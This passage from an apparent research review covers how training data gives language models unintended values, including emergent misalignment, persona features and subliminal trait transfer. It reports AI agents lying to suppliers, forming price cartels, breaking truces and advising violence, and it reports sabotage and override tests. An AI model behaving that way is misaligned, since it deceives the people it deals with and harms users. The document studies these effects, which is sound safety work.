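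The opinions also spread to questions that the training had not covered, though the shift was smaller than on covered questions. On the uncovered questions, a model's leaning followed the data most clearly when the mixture was between 30 and 70 per cent, and levelled off outside that range. This spread is the more important result for unintended values, because it means that a developer cannot identify all of a model's likely opinions from the subjects in its training data. For example, a few hundred one-sided answers about taxes might affect what the model says about schools.

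The order of training also mattered. Liu and colleagues tried SFT alone and SFT followed by DPO, by a reinforcement learning method called GRPO, or by both in either order. Sequences that ended in GRPO amplified the imbalance least. But for removing an opinion that a Llama model had already learned, a second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mixture worked from every starting point. With DPO, balanced data barely changed the model's leaning, and undoing a strong leaning took data in which a clear majority of examples favored the other side. Some sequences that included GRPO could not restore the balance with any mixture. As in *Value Drifts*, preference training tended to preserve the opinions learned during SFT.

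Two models with the same political-leaning score can differ in how easily they switch answers. The researchers compared Llama models that had no clear party leaning after two stages of training. Some had been neutral from the start, while others had begun partisan and moved to the middle. When told that some source endorsed the opposing answer, the always-neutral models switched on 21 per cent of questions and the formerly partisan ones on 1 to 4 per cent. When told outright to ignore earlier instructions and choose the opposing answer, the always-neutral models switched on 58 per cent and the formerly partisan ones on 5 to 7 per cent.

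Training on evenly mixed answers seems to have left the models with no leaning and little resistance to appeals to authority. The second effect would be hard to predict from reading the balanced dataset. However, the comparison covers only one base model and one subject, and the models may defer because contradictory answers to the same question left them unsure.

Survey answers with fixed options are a simplified stand-in for real instruction data, where opinions are scattered through advice, summaries and asides. However, the team found that amplification persisted when they diluted the opinions with ordinary tasks, and when they started from models that already had instruction training.

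### Tracing the values of Olmo 3

*Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (Sun, Conmy and Engels, 2026) examines when the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model acquired its values, by testing the versions of Olmo 3 that the Allen Institute published from each stage of training. Each of the 43,960 test requests sets two values against each other, from a list of 265 that includes "trauma responsiveness" and "luxury". A model judge decides how far each answer favours either value, and the combined results are used to rank the values. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* covers the same work at greater length.

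Safety values rose in the ranking during SFT, which included examples written to promote them, and fell again during DPO. The final stage of reinforcement learning changed little, perhaps because it rewarded only answers that a program could check. In one example, the model had learned during DPO to validate the beliefs of a user showing signs of psychosis. In an article about its preference data, Ai2 (2026) acknowledged the general risk that such training may "strengthen a behavior no one thought to test for".

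This may not contradict the finding that preference optimisation changes little, because *Value Drifts* measured positions on public issues and the Olmo study measured a much wider range of conduct. Two answers can take the same position on immigration while one goes much further in doing whatever the user asks. The paired answers in Olmo's preference data may have differed little in politics but a lot in compliance.

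The main change does seem to have been in compliance. Sun and colleagues tried to predict the effects of DPO from the data alone, by comparing the model's internal activity on preferred and rejected answers with the activity typical of each value. The predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.741, where 1 would be a perfect match. They then found that most of the change came from the model becoming less inclined to refuse. Many of the 265 values rise or fall together with refusal, so this one change largely accounted for the apparent shift in dozens of values.

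*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* reports two further experiments on how models acquire such a habit. When the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a sample of Olmo's pairs, values associated with refusal rose, and the changes were larger than with the original labels. Pushing the model further in the direction SFT had taken it was easier than moving it back, which Bhatia and colleagues also found with DPO.

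The other experiment used the part of HH-RLHF that Anthropic collected to make models harmless. The preferred answers are safer than the rejected ones, yet training on these pairs made the Olmo model less safe, because both answers in a typical pair were less safe than what the model would already have said. The value gap therefore isn't enough to predict the outcome, which also depends on what the model was like before training. This fits Martin's point that a hidden curriculum is specific to the learner.

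Finding the examples responsible is harder than finding the training stage. The researchers' predictions were about as good when they used only 1 per cent of a dataset, which suggests that its values were spread thinly throughout it. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, had the same difficulty with Olmo's SFT data. They removed the examples that seemed to teach a liberal lean or a habit of presenting both sides, but the retrained models changed very little.

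Some researchers now try to start from data with no values in it. For *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026), the team used a model to screen 50,000 examples from a public instruction set, discarded any that touched on one of 66 values, and fine-tuned its models on 19,748 of the rest. Removing explicit opinions is sensible but may not be enough. In their last experiment, Liu and colleagues had models with known leanings answer ordinary test questions, including school mathematics, and trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models picked up the original models' leanings on political party, education and religion, although none of the questions asked for an opinion.

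## Narrow lessons that change a model's wider conduct

Liu and colleagues found that opinions spread from the survey questions in their training data to other survey questions. Behaviour can spread much further, for example from computer code to everyday advice. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on one narrow kind of bad conduct, and it then behaved badly on subjects the fine-tuning didn't cover. They discovered the effect by accident, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), one of many later attempts to explain it.

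### Insecure code without a warning

Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw. The user did not ask for flawed code, and the assistant does not mention the flaw. When the researchers then asked the model open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, it began praising dictators and recommending crimes, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026).

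*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) cites reported misalignment rates of roughly 20 per cent of answers for GPT-4o and about 50 per cent for the later GPT-4.1. A good explanation also has to account for the roughly 80 per cent of GPT-4o's answers that were acceptable.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two comparison datasets, whose results *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises.

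| Assistant's code | User's request | Bad behaviour on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary help with a program | Yes |
| Secure | Ordinary help with a program | No comparable effect |
| Insecure | Vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security course | Largely absent |

The secure code shows that fine-tuning on programming does not cause the problem by itself. Vulnerable code is not enough to cause it either, because the third dataset contains the same vulnerable code as the first and did not have that effect. The two datasets differ only in the requests, which made the code a helpful answer in the third and a betrayal of the user in the first. An auditor who read only the assistant's responses could not have told the two datasets apart.

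The effect appears in models from more than one company. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models on the same data. GPT-4o rated 30 answers to each of eight open-ended questions for alignment, and all four models received lower ratings after training on insecure code.

Of the cases so far, this comes closest to a laboratory demonstration of an unintended value. The training data contained treacherous behavior, the models learned a broader form of it, and changing the requests in the data largely removed the effect. The researchers chose the insecure code deliberately, but they did not intend to make a model that praises dictators.

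### Old names for birds

Betley and another group of co-authors later produced a similar effect with harmless data. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), they fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. The model then behaved as if it lived in the 19th century, even in conversations unrelated to birds. For example, it described the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. Training on modern bird names did not have this effect.

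A filter for toxic or dangerous text would remove nothing from a list of old bird names. Each name was once correct, and a reader checking them one at a time might notice only that some were unfamiliar. As with the Maya stories, the model learns from the pattern across the examples.

An old book in a training corpus does not necessarily make a model behave as if it were living when the book was published. A digitised field guide from the 1830s is usually recognisable as old from its title page, prose and subject matter, so a model can learn that such names belong to such books. In the fine-tuning data, by contrast, the assistant used the old names in its own answers, with nothing to mark them as quotation or history.

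### Guessing who wrote the data

The leading explanation for both results is the persona account. To predict text by many kinds of writers in pretraining, a model must pick up clues about who is writing. On this account, fine-tuning makes the model more likely to write as the kind of character who would plausibly have written the training data, even when it answers questions on other subjects. A programmer who knowingly hands over flawed code without saying so is probably malicious, and malicious people give bad advice about other things. Similarly, someone who uses obsolete bird names may well think the telegraph is a recent invention.

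The reasoning resembles Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence:

P(character | data) ∝ P(character) × P(data | character)

The probability of a character after training depends on its probability before training multiplied by the probability that it would write the training data.

This helps to explain why a model might settle on a saboteur even though careless programmers are much more common. Suppose that a careless programmer is 1,000 times as likely as a saboteur at the start, and that the careless programmer leaves a security hole in 30 per cent of programs and the saboteur in 90 per cent. Each flawed program triples the odds of a saboteur. Ten flawed programs in a row multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, which makes the saboteur about 59 times as likely as the careless programmer.

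An honest teacher would be as likely as a saboteur to write the flawed code in the security course, so the examples don't change the odds between the two. The persona account therefore predicts the result of the most important control.

Taken literally, however, the formula implies that after 6,000 flawed programs the saboteur would be a near certainty and would answer every question, yet GPT-4o misbehaved in only a fifth of its answers. Fine-tuning adjusts a network's weights in small steps rather than selecting from a list of characters. It can also teach the model to write bad code without changing how it behaves elsewhere, and presumably it does this to some extent while also shifting the model's character.

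The persona account also suggests that a chatbot trained on the Maya stories might come to resemble their author rather than the patient or the doctor. That author is someone who thinks a child should apologise for questioning a doctor. Nobody has tested this on such stories.

### Looking for the character inside the model

If fine-tuning promotes a character that the model learned in pretraining, researchers should be able to find traces of it in the model's internal activity. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for these traces with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks internal activity down into features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of content. They compared the features before and after fine-tuning and found several that corresponded to misaligned personas. One, which they called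 a toxic persona, controlled the bad behaviour most strongly and could be used to predict whether a model would show it.

Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment in models that had never had safety training. This counts against the theory that fine-tuning on bad code only removes safety training and exposes the behaviour it had suppressed. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples restored its good behaviour. This gives developers a way to repair such models, but it also means that a later stage of training can hide what an earlier dataset taught.

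*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on four open models. Fine-tuning strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception, manipulation and jailbreak personas (characters that users invoke to get around a model's rules), and weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant. Artificially strengthening single features made well-behaved models misbehave at rates of up to 62 per cent. The team searched a million web documents from a pretraining corpus for text associated with the relevant features, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

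The search results fit Tice and colleagues' finding that web text about AI affects how a base model behaves. But finding stories about villains that activate a feature does not prove that the stories created it. Showing that would require pretraining a model without those stories and then fine-tuning it on the same bad data.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* provides the strongest test of cause and effect, using a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Four harmful datasets on unrelated subjects shared a small set of directions in the model's internal activity, and those directions existed before any fine-tuning. Blocking them throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned raised misalignment to as much as 45.4 per cent. The experiments covered only one model, so the exact figures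 may not carry over to others.

In the same paper, spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects made the broad misalignment worse. The persona account predicts this, though one might expect dilution to help. Bad code alone might come from someone who is harmful only when writing code, but when bad medical advice and bad financial advice come from the same source, a generally malicious character becomes the simpler explanation.

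How far a behaviour spreads also depends on whose voice the training data is in. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) trained models to behave in certain ways under a prefix, a line of text that sets up a character such as "Playful Mentor" or "Competitor". Some of the models first went through a stage that made them respond under the prefix much as they did by default. The paper then measured narrowness, or how far the new behaviour stayed confined to the context where the model had learned it. The extra stage reduced narrowness in all nine conditions tested. For reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), narrowness fell from 34.6 points to 2.0 under the Competitor prefix and from 18.5 to −0.1 under Playful Mentor.

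Bad habits therefore spread most easily when a model learns them from examples written in something close to its usual style, as most instruction data is.

The amount of spread may also be fairly predictable. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) fine-tuned five models and compared how often a trained persona appeared on prompts like the training data and on other prompts. After a standard statistical transformation, the two rates often fell along a straight line. A developer who had measured this line for a model could estimate a dataset's wider side effects from its effects on prompts like the training data, at least for personas like those in the study. Unsafe behaviour spread more when training was restricted to a model's earlier layers than when it was restricted to later ones.

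### Rival explanations

These findings support the idea that models contain something like a general disposition to misbehave, which bad data can strengthen. It is less clear that this disposition is a character. A direction in a network's activity that makes answers more harmful might represent a villain or harm in general. Strengthening either would make a model recommend crimes, so that behavior does not show which one the direction represents.

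One alternative explanation is that "be harmful" is easier to learn than "be harmful only in code". *Follow the Gradient* describes earlier work which found that different harmful datasets push a model towards the same general solution, and that this solution is more stable and fits the training data better than a narrow one. This explanation is compatible with the persona account, since a familiar character is easy to learn. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* combines the two, treating the persona as a shortcut that the model learns because it reduces errors quickly.

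Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the training schedule to look for a model that had learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They did not find a convincing one. They also found that a model's internal activity on a test question before fine-tuning could predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. The damage is therefore uneven, and which questions it affects depends partly on what the model was like before fine-tuning.

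That finding suggests an explanation that doesn't require a villainous persona. The new behaviour may spread to whatever questions the model already represents in a similar way to the training prompts. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* explores this possibility by asking whether the spread would be surprising from the base model's point of view. It criticises persona research for relying on "complicated, subjectively defined manipulations" of a model's internal representations. Similarity would also explain the bird names, if a model represents old bird names and other old facts in related ways. It explains the security-course control less well, unless the representation of a piece of code also reflects why somebody asked for it.

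*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) offers a simpler explanation for many odd behaviours. Developers assemble fine-tuning data from many sources, each meant to teach one thing, and a model can learn accidental patterns within a source. In one experiment, models trained on examples of rejecting false claims began to reject true ones as well. Removing some of those examples, or adding examples in which the assistant accepted a true claim, reduced the problem. This can be explained without a contrarian character, since the data taught the model to contradict people and included too few examples of agreeing with them. Wei and colleagues blamed sycophancy on the reverse gap.

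Part of the effect may also come from how researchers measure it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) reports that misalignment rates change substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or cut-off. The usual score does not separate malice from a general loss of ability, so a model that fine-tuning has merely made incoherent may count as misaligned. The paper therefore compares each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one and reports changes in both ability and conduct. It notes that different harmful datasets can produce different kinds of misbehaviour, and it treats the cause of the spread as an open question.

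Incoherence cannot explain all of the results, because the security-course control should have damaged a model's abilities about as much as the original data did. The two controls show that the apparent purpose of an answer affects what a model learns from it. The persona account explains this more naturally than the other accounts do, but a model could produce these results without containing anything as complete as a character.

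### What Anthropic removed from Claude Opus 4.8

Betley and colleagues built their datasets to study side effects. Anthropic found one in the training of Claude Opus 4.7, a model it had already released, and disclosed it in the system card for the next version, Claude Opus 4.8. A system card is a developer's published report on a new model's abilities and safety.

The disclosure comes in a short passage about tests by Andon Labs, a company that measures how AI agents run businesses. Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.7 "had training that focused on business skills and robustness against adversarial agents", meaning other programs that try to cheat or exploit the model, such as fraudulent suppliers. Anthropic found that this training "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty" and removed it for Opus 4.8.

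In that passage, Anthropic does not describe the training examples or say how many there were. It mentions "training environments", a term that usually refers to simulated tasks for reinforcement learning, but does not say what earned a reward in them. It also does not report how often the model was dishonest with and without the training, or explain how it traced the problem. Its wording allows for other causes ("contributed") and other kinds of misbehaviour ("including").

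With the word "inadvertently", Anthropic said that it had not aimed at the result, which meets the fourth of the four conditions for an unintended value. The case is unusual because outsiders can seldom learn what a developer intended. Andon Labs had seen the dishonesty in the model's behaviour, which meets the second condition. But nobody outside the company can check whether the training data contained dishonesty, and the only evidence that the data caused it is Anthropic's word. Comparing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 cannot replace a controlled experiment, because the models may differ in many other ways.

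It is also unclear how far the dishonesty spread. If the business training had worked like training on insecure code, Opus 4.7 should have misbehaved in settings unrelated to business. Anthropic reports that misleading reasoning, in which a model's written thinking gives a false impression of what it then does, fell by more than half from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8. Removing the business training might have caused this, though Anthropic does not make that connection. The UK AI Security Institute tested whether the models would sabotage AI safety research and found that Opus 4.8 behaved much like Opus 4.7. An early version of Opus 4.8 never began any sabotage on its own. When the testers inserted the beginning of an attempt, it continued 1 per cent of the time, while Opus 4.7 never did.

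The training may have rewarded lying directly, so that the model learned to lie where it helped. Or it may have rewarded only profit and resistance to fraud, and the model came to act like a ruthless trader. The second would more closely resemble emergent misalignment, but we can't tell from what Anthropic disclosed which one happened.

### The cost in simulated business

Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2 test gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. The model finds suppliers by email, negotiates, orders stock and sets prices, and its score is the money in its account at the end. Some suppliers are adversarial, as Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* notes, so resisting fraud is part of the task. Anthropic published scores for two effort levels, which control how much a model reasons before acting.

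| | High effort | Maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | $7,971 | $10,937 |
| Opus 4.8 | $5,787 | $2,992 |
| Difference | $2,184 | $7,945 |

Anthropic attributes the drop to Opus 4.8 being easier to cheat and worse at negotiating. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) supports both points. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for an overpriced "membership". Opus 4.7 also talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. The removed training was meant to teach the model to resist fraud and negotiate.

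The removal of business training cannot be the whole explanation, at least not in any simple way. In the table, moving from high to maximum effort raised Opus 4.7's balance by $2,966 but lowered Opus 4.8's by $2,795. The removal does not obviously explain why more effort would reduce a model's balance.

Andon Labs has another hypothesis for this part of the drop, which is that Opus 4.8 kept forgetting what it had been doing. A model can process only so much text at once, so when a long task exceeds that limit, the system compacts the earlier material into a shorter version and details get lost. At maximum effort, Opus 4.8 produced about five times as many reasoning tokens as it did at high effort, or as Opus 4.7 did at maximum, which led to more than twice as many compactions.

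Some of the other failures fit this well. Opus 4.8 often left its machine mostly empty, and it rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times in a run while writing many overlapping notes. It also did poorly on Blueprint-Bench 2, which Andon Labs lists among its robot tests, so at least one weakness lay outside business.

Older evidence on memory counts against this hypothesis. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), which introduced the original version of the test, found no clear link between models' breakdowns and when their available space filled up. However, the models in that study were much weaker, and a breakdown at one moment is different from a gradual loss of detail over many compactions. Running Opus 4.8 at maximum effort with more space would test the hypothesis directly.

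Andon Labs reported that Opus 4.7 formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used its control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. It later found no cases of Opus 4.8 lying or seeking power in these ways. The model still fixed prices with competitors, but less often. In one run it considered whether this counted as collusion, concluded that the simulation's rules did not forbid it, and raised its prices on the main drinks by about 34 per cent.

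When Opus 4.8 turned down a dishonest opportunity, it tended to reason about the risk of punishment, whereas the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 had more often reasoned about ethics. Removing the business training therefore did not fully restore the earlier models' way of reasoning. Opus 4.6 had also behaved deceptively on the test. In this passage, Anthropic names only Opus 4.7 as having had the business training, so it is unclear whether similar training caused the deception in Opus 4.6.

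### The dishonesty returns

Two weeks after Andon Labs reported on Opus 4.8, its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described a partial return to the older behaviour in Claude Fable 5. The model falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price, and it planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten if the two models were equally prone to collusion, so the cartel counts alone are weak evidence. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude, but even allowing for that, its rate of emails coordinating prices was more than twice Opus 4.8's.

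Despite its dishonesty, Fable 5 earned less than Opus 4.7 at every effort level. It also finished behind Opus 4.8 in Vending-Bench Arena, a version of the test in which models compete at the same location. If the removed training had supplied ruthlessness and business skill as linked traits, both should have returned together.

Both returned with Claude Opus 5. On Andon Labs' public leaderboard, *Vending-Bench 2*, it averages $11,182, plus or minus about $2,100, which puts it level with Opus 4.7. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) relays Andon Labs' findings that the model invented competitors' quotes and broke 11 truces with rival agents. Across six arena games, it paid customers $8.54 in refunds, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won.

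Collusion and lying had usually appeared together, but they did not in the next Opus model. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part, but it did lie to suppliers. It once cut the prices it had really paid by about 21% and told a new supplier that its last distributor had charged the lower prices. Forgetfulness does not explain this, because Andon Labs counts a false figure as a lie only if the model could see the true one at the time or its reasoning shows that it made the number up.

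| Model | Balance in the solo test | Price-fixing | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Yes | Lied about refunds |
| Opus 4.8 | $2,992 at maximum effort, $5,787 at high | Yes, less often | None found |
| Fable 5 | Below Opus 4.7 at every effort | Yes, and started cartels itself | Invented a rival quote |
| Opus 5 | $11,182 | In all six arena games | Invented rival quotes |
| Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Refused | Invented past prices |

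Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4.8 card that it was working on new training to improve business skills while keeping the model honest. If Fable 5 or Opus 5 had such training, it may have taught dishonesty again. Otherwise, the dishonesty came from elsewhere, perhaps from other tasks that rewarded winning. Andon Labs' tests measure only the finished models' behavior, so they cannot show which explanation is correct. Anthropic's account of Opus 4.7 could still be right, since a habit can have more than one source, but the later results make it unlikely that one block of business training explains dishonesty across the Claude models.

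Andon Labs' September results also weaken the idea that a model must be dishonest to do well in business. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, $15,515, and Andon Labs never caught it lying. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model, lied to suppliers and earned about $1,100 less.

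## Traits passed on through data that never mentions them

A careful reader could notice something in the insecure code and the old bird names, but much less in the ordinary test answers from which Liu and colleagues' smaller models picked up political leanings. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) had already reported a starker case, in which the training data contained only numbers. In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait by training on another model's output, even though that output is unrelated to the trait. *Nature* published the research in April 2026.

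### Owls in the numbers

The experiments follow the same four steps.

1. The team gave a model a trait, either by instructing it (to love owls, for example) or by fine-tuning it. This model is the teacher.
2. The teacher wrote data on an unrelated subject. It continued number sequences, wrote code or reasoned through mathematics problems.
3. A filter removed every reference to the trait. For number sequences, it kept only answers in a strict format, so no words could get through.
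4. The team fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on what was left. They then asked this model, the student, about the trait in many different wordings.

Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that, with GPT-4.1 as both teacher and student, a student trained on the teacher's numbers named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60 per cent of the time. A student trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite named that animal or tree 12 per cent of the time, so training on numbers does not by itself explain the preference.

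The team also used misaligned teachers, including one fine-tuned on insecure code. Scientific American reports that the team removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, and that the students still gave harmful answers. In another version, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems, and the team kept only correct answers whose reasoning looked harmless. Students trained on this reasoning became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not.

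The title of Live Science's article *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* comes from a student model's advice to a user who was fed up with their husband. According to a secondhand summary, besthub.dev's *How Subconscious Learning in Large Language Models Can Transfer Behavioral Biases*, about 10 per cent of the student model's answers were violent, antisocial or deceptive, compared with under 1 per cent for the control models.

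Cloud and colleagues checked whether the filter had missed any sign of the trait. They asked language models to spot it in the data, put examples in a prompt for models to learn from, and read many examples themselves. None of these checks reliably revealed the trait.

Tests with different student models provide better evidence. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano passed on its preference to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Alibaba's Qwen2.5. If the numbers had contained a hint about owls that any capable model could detect, Qwen should have learned the preference too. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, and Cloud and colleagues think this is probably because OpenAI trained both from the same partly trained model. The abstract of the *Nature* version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), limits the effect to teachers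 and students with "the same (or behaviourally matched) base models".

### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if the student and teacher started from the same weights, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs, whatever their subject, moves the student towards the teacher.

Suppose that training on the trait changed the teacher's weights by d, a list with one number for each weight, and that the student still has the original weights. For a given input, let J be a table of how much each of the model's outputs changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by roughly Jd. A training step to reduce the squared difference moves the student's weights by

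ηJᵀJd

where η is the step size, with constant factors folded in, and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. To check whether this is a move towards the teacher, take the dot product of the step with d, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The dot product is positive when two lists of numbers point in broadly the same direction. In this case it is

d · (ηJᵀJd) = η|Jd|²

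which is a square multiplied by a positive number, so it can't be negative.

The argument holds whatever the input is about, so it applies to a number sequence as well as to a question about owls. If the teacher acquired d through one small training step on the trait, d is also the direction in which a model picks up that trait fastest, so a student that moves in that direction picks up a little of it.

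### A model with two weights

The simplest example is a model with two weights, whose output is the dot product of its weights with the input x. A training step moves the student by η(x·d)x, whose dot product with d is η(x·d)².

Suppose the teacher's first weight is 1 higher than the student's and its second weight is 2 higher, so d = (1, 2). The student is trained on the input x = (3, −1) with η = 0.1.

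- The teacher's output exceeds the student's by x·d = 3×1 + (−1)×2 = 1.
- The student's weights move by 0.1 × 1 × (3, −1) = (0.3, −0.1).
- The dot product of this step with d is 0.3×1 + (−0.1)×2 = 0.1, which equals η(x·d)².

The student's second weight moved away from the teacher's, but its first weight moved close enough to the teacher's that the total squared distance still fell from 5 to 4.9.

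Suppose the input (1, 2) stands for a question about favourite animals, and a higher output means a stronger preference for owls. The teacher's score on this question starts 5 points above the student's. The training step on x raises the student's score by 0.1, although the student has never seen the question. A second step, on the input (1, 3), happens to give the student the teacher's full preference for owls.

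A different starting point can reverse the effect. Suppose the student also differs from the teacher by (−2, 0) for reasons unrelated to owls, which makes the total gap (−1, 2). Training on the same x now moves the student by (−1.5, 0.5). The student still moves towards the teacher overall, but its owl score falls by 0.5. When the two models start from the same weights, the trait accounts for the whole gap, so no unrelated difference affects how the student moves. Large networks with different starting points have a further problem, because the same weight may have a different function in each.

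The step must also be small. With η = 0.3 instead of 0.1, the student in the first example would overshoot, and the squared distance would rise to 5.3.

### What real training changes

Real training takes many steps, and after the first one the student no longer has the weights that the proof assumes. The teacher has usually taken many steps as well, so d no longer points straight at the trait. In the owl experiment there is no d, because the teacher is the original model with an added instruction, so it has the same weights the student starts with.

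*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) works through the mathematics for many steps. The weights drift and the training examples interfere with one another, so only part of the update keeps the square form.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the remaining push is enough. Like Cloud and colleagues, they used a small network for recognising handwritten digits. It has one output for each of the ten digits and three spare outputs that stand for nothing. The teacher learned to recognise digits with the first ten outputs. The student started from the same weights and learned only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise.

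Although the student had never trained on a picture of a digit, it then recognised 55 per cent of digits on average over 100 runs, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing. Most of this ability came from a very slight bias towards digit recognition, repeated over about 300 steps. The student moved in a helpful direction on 78 per cent of steps, but the average cosine similarity between its movement and the most helpful direction was 0.0075, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. When the researchers removed the helpful part of each step, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, though the student still learned to match the spare outputs just as well.

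They also tried a proposed defence called liminal training, which keeps the student close to its original behaviour early in training and then gradually relaxes this constraint. With this defence, average accuracy was still 49 per cent.

This student was trained on the teacher's exact outputs, but language models usually learn from less information. A student trained on number sequences gets only the numbers sampled from the teacher's probabilities. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) compares the two kinds of training. The first training steps are almost identical, but students trained on the teacher's full probabilities can acquire its trait from hundreds of examples. When students are trained only on samples, random errors build up, and they need many more examples to overcome them.

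### What carries the trait

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for cases where the teacher's preference comes only from an instruction. They found that an instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity mostly in one direction, and that a student trained on numbers the teacher wrote under that instruction shifts in nearly the same direction. When they blocked this direction in the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. The result resembles the evidence for the persona account, in which a few directions in a model's activity controlled much of its bad behaviour.

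The explanation also helps predict which traits will spread. Pushing a Qwen model along the direction corresponding to raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs did not make it favour that animal, and subliminal learning failed for all four.

It is less clear how a fondness for cats affects a list of numbers. The link could be meaningful; for example, a model told to love cats might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) tested this by adding random noise to the weights that the teacher and student share. Noise should weaken the effect by blurring meaningful associations. Instead, the change in preference became 1.9 times as large in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as large in a Llama model. This suggests that the link is mostly an accident of the particular network and would be different in another.

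In some models, a trait can pass from teacher to student through how often each number appears in the training data. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced a teacher's sequences with numbers drawn at random in the same proportions. Students still acquired 40 to 92 per cent of the original effect in Pythia, a family of small open models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in four small OLMo models. In earlier experiments on larger models already trained to follow instructions, shuffling the teacher's numbers removed most of the effect. Developers therefore can't assume that scrambling data will remove the trait.

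Subliminal learning also occurs in models that process images. In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a student trained on a teacher's numerical labels for an unrelated task acquired part of the teacher's visual preference and some of its wording. After animal names were removed, the student's text was closer to the teacher's than a control student's text was on 168 examples, further away on 71 and equally close on 95.

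### A fragile effect, or too little data

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on LoRA, a common shortcut in fine-tuning. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, and a setting called the rank determines how many are added. With 10,000 training examples, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all of the model's weights.

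Subliminal learning also depended on the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. At one rank, a Qwen model trained and tested with its usual system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of answers, up from 8.9 per cent before training. When tested without that prompt, the same model mentioned them in only 12.9 per cent. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way for a trait to spread.

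A reply by Lawrence Feng, *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* (2026), shows that part of this fragility came from the training settings. When Feng adjusted the step size for each rank and used far more data, the effect appeared at every rank. It also appeared when he trained all the weights, though coming close to the LoRA results took up to a million examples. New examples mattered more than repetition. At the higher ranks, training twice on 25,800 examples had more effect than training 40 times on 10,000.

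In one run of Feng's experiments, the student almost never named a cat as its favourite animal during the first thousand steps, but the probability it gave to "cat" rose throughout. Anyone testing the model only by counting its answers would have missed the preference until it suddenly appeared in them.

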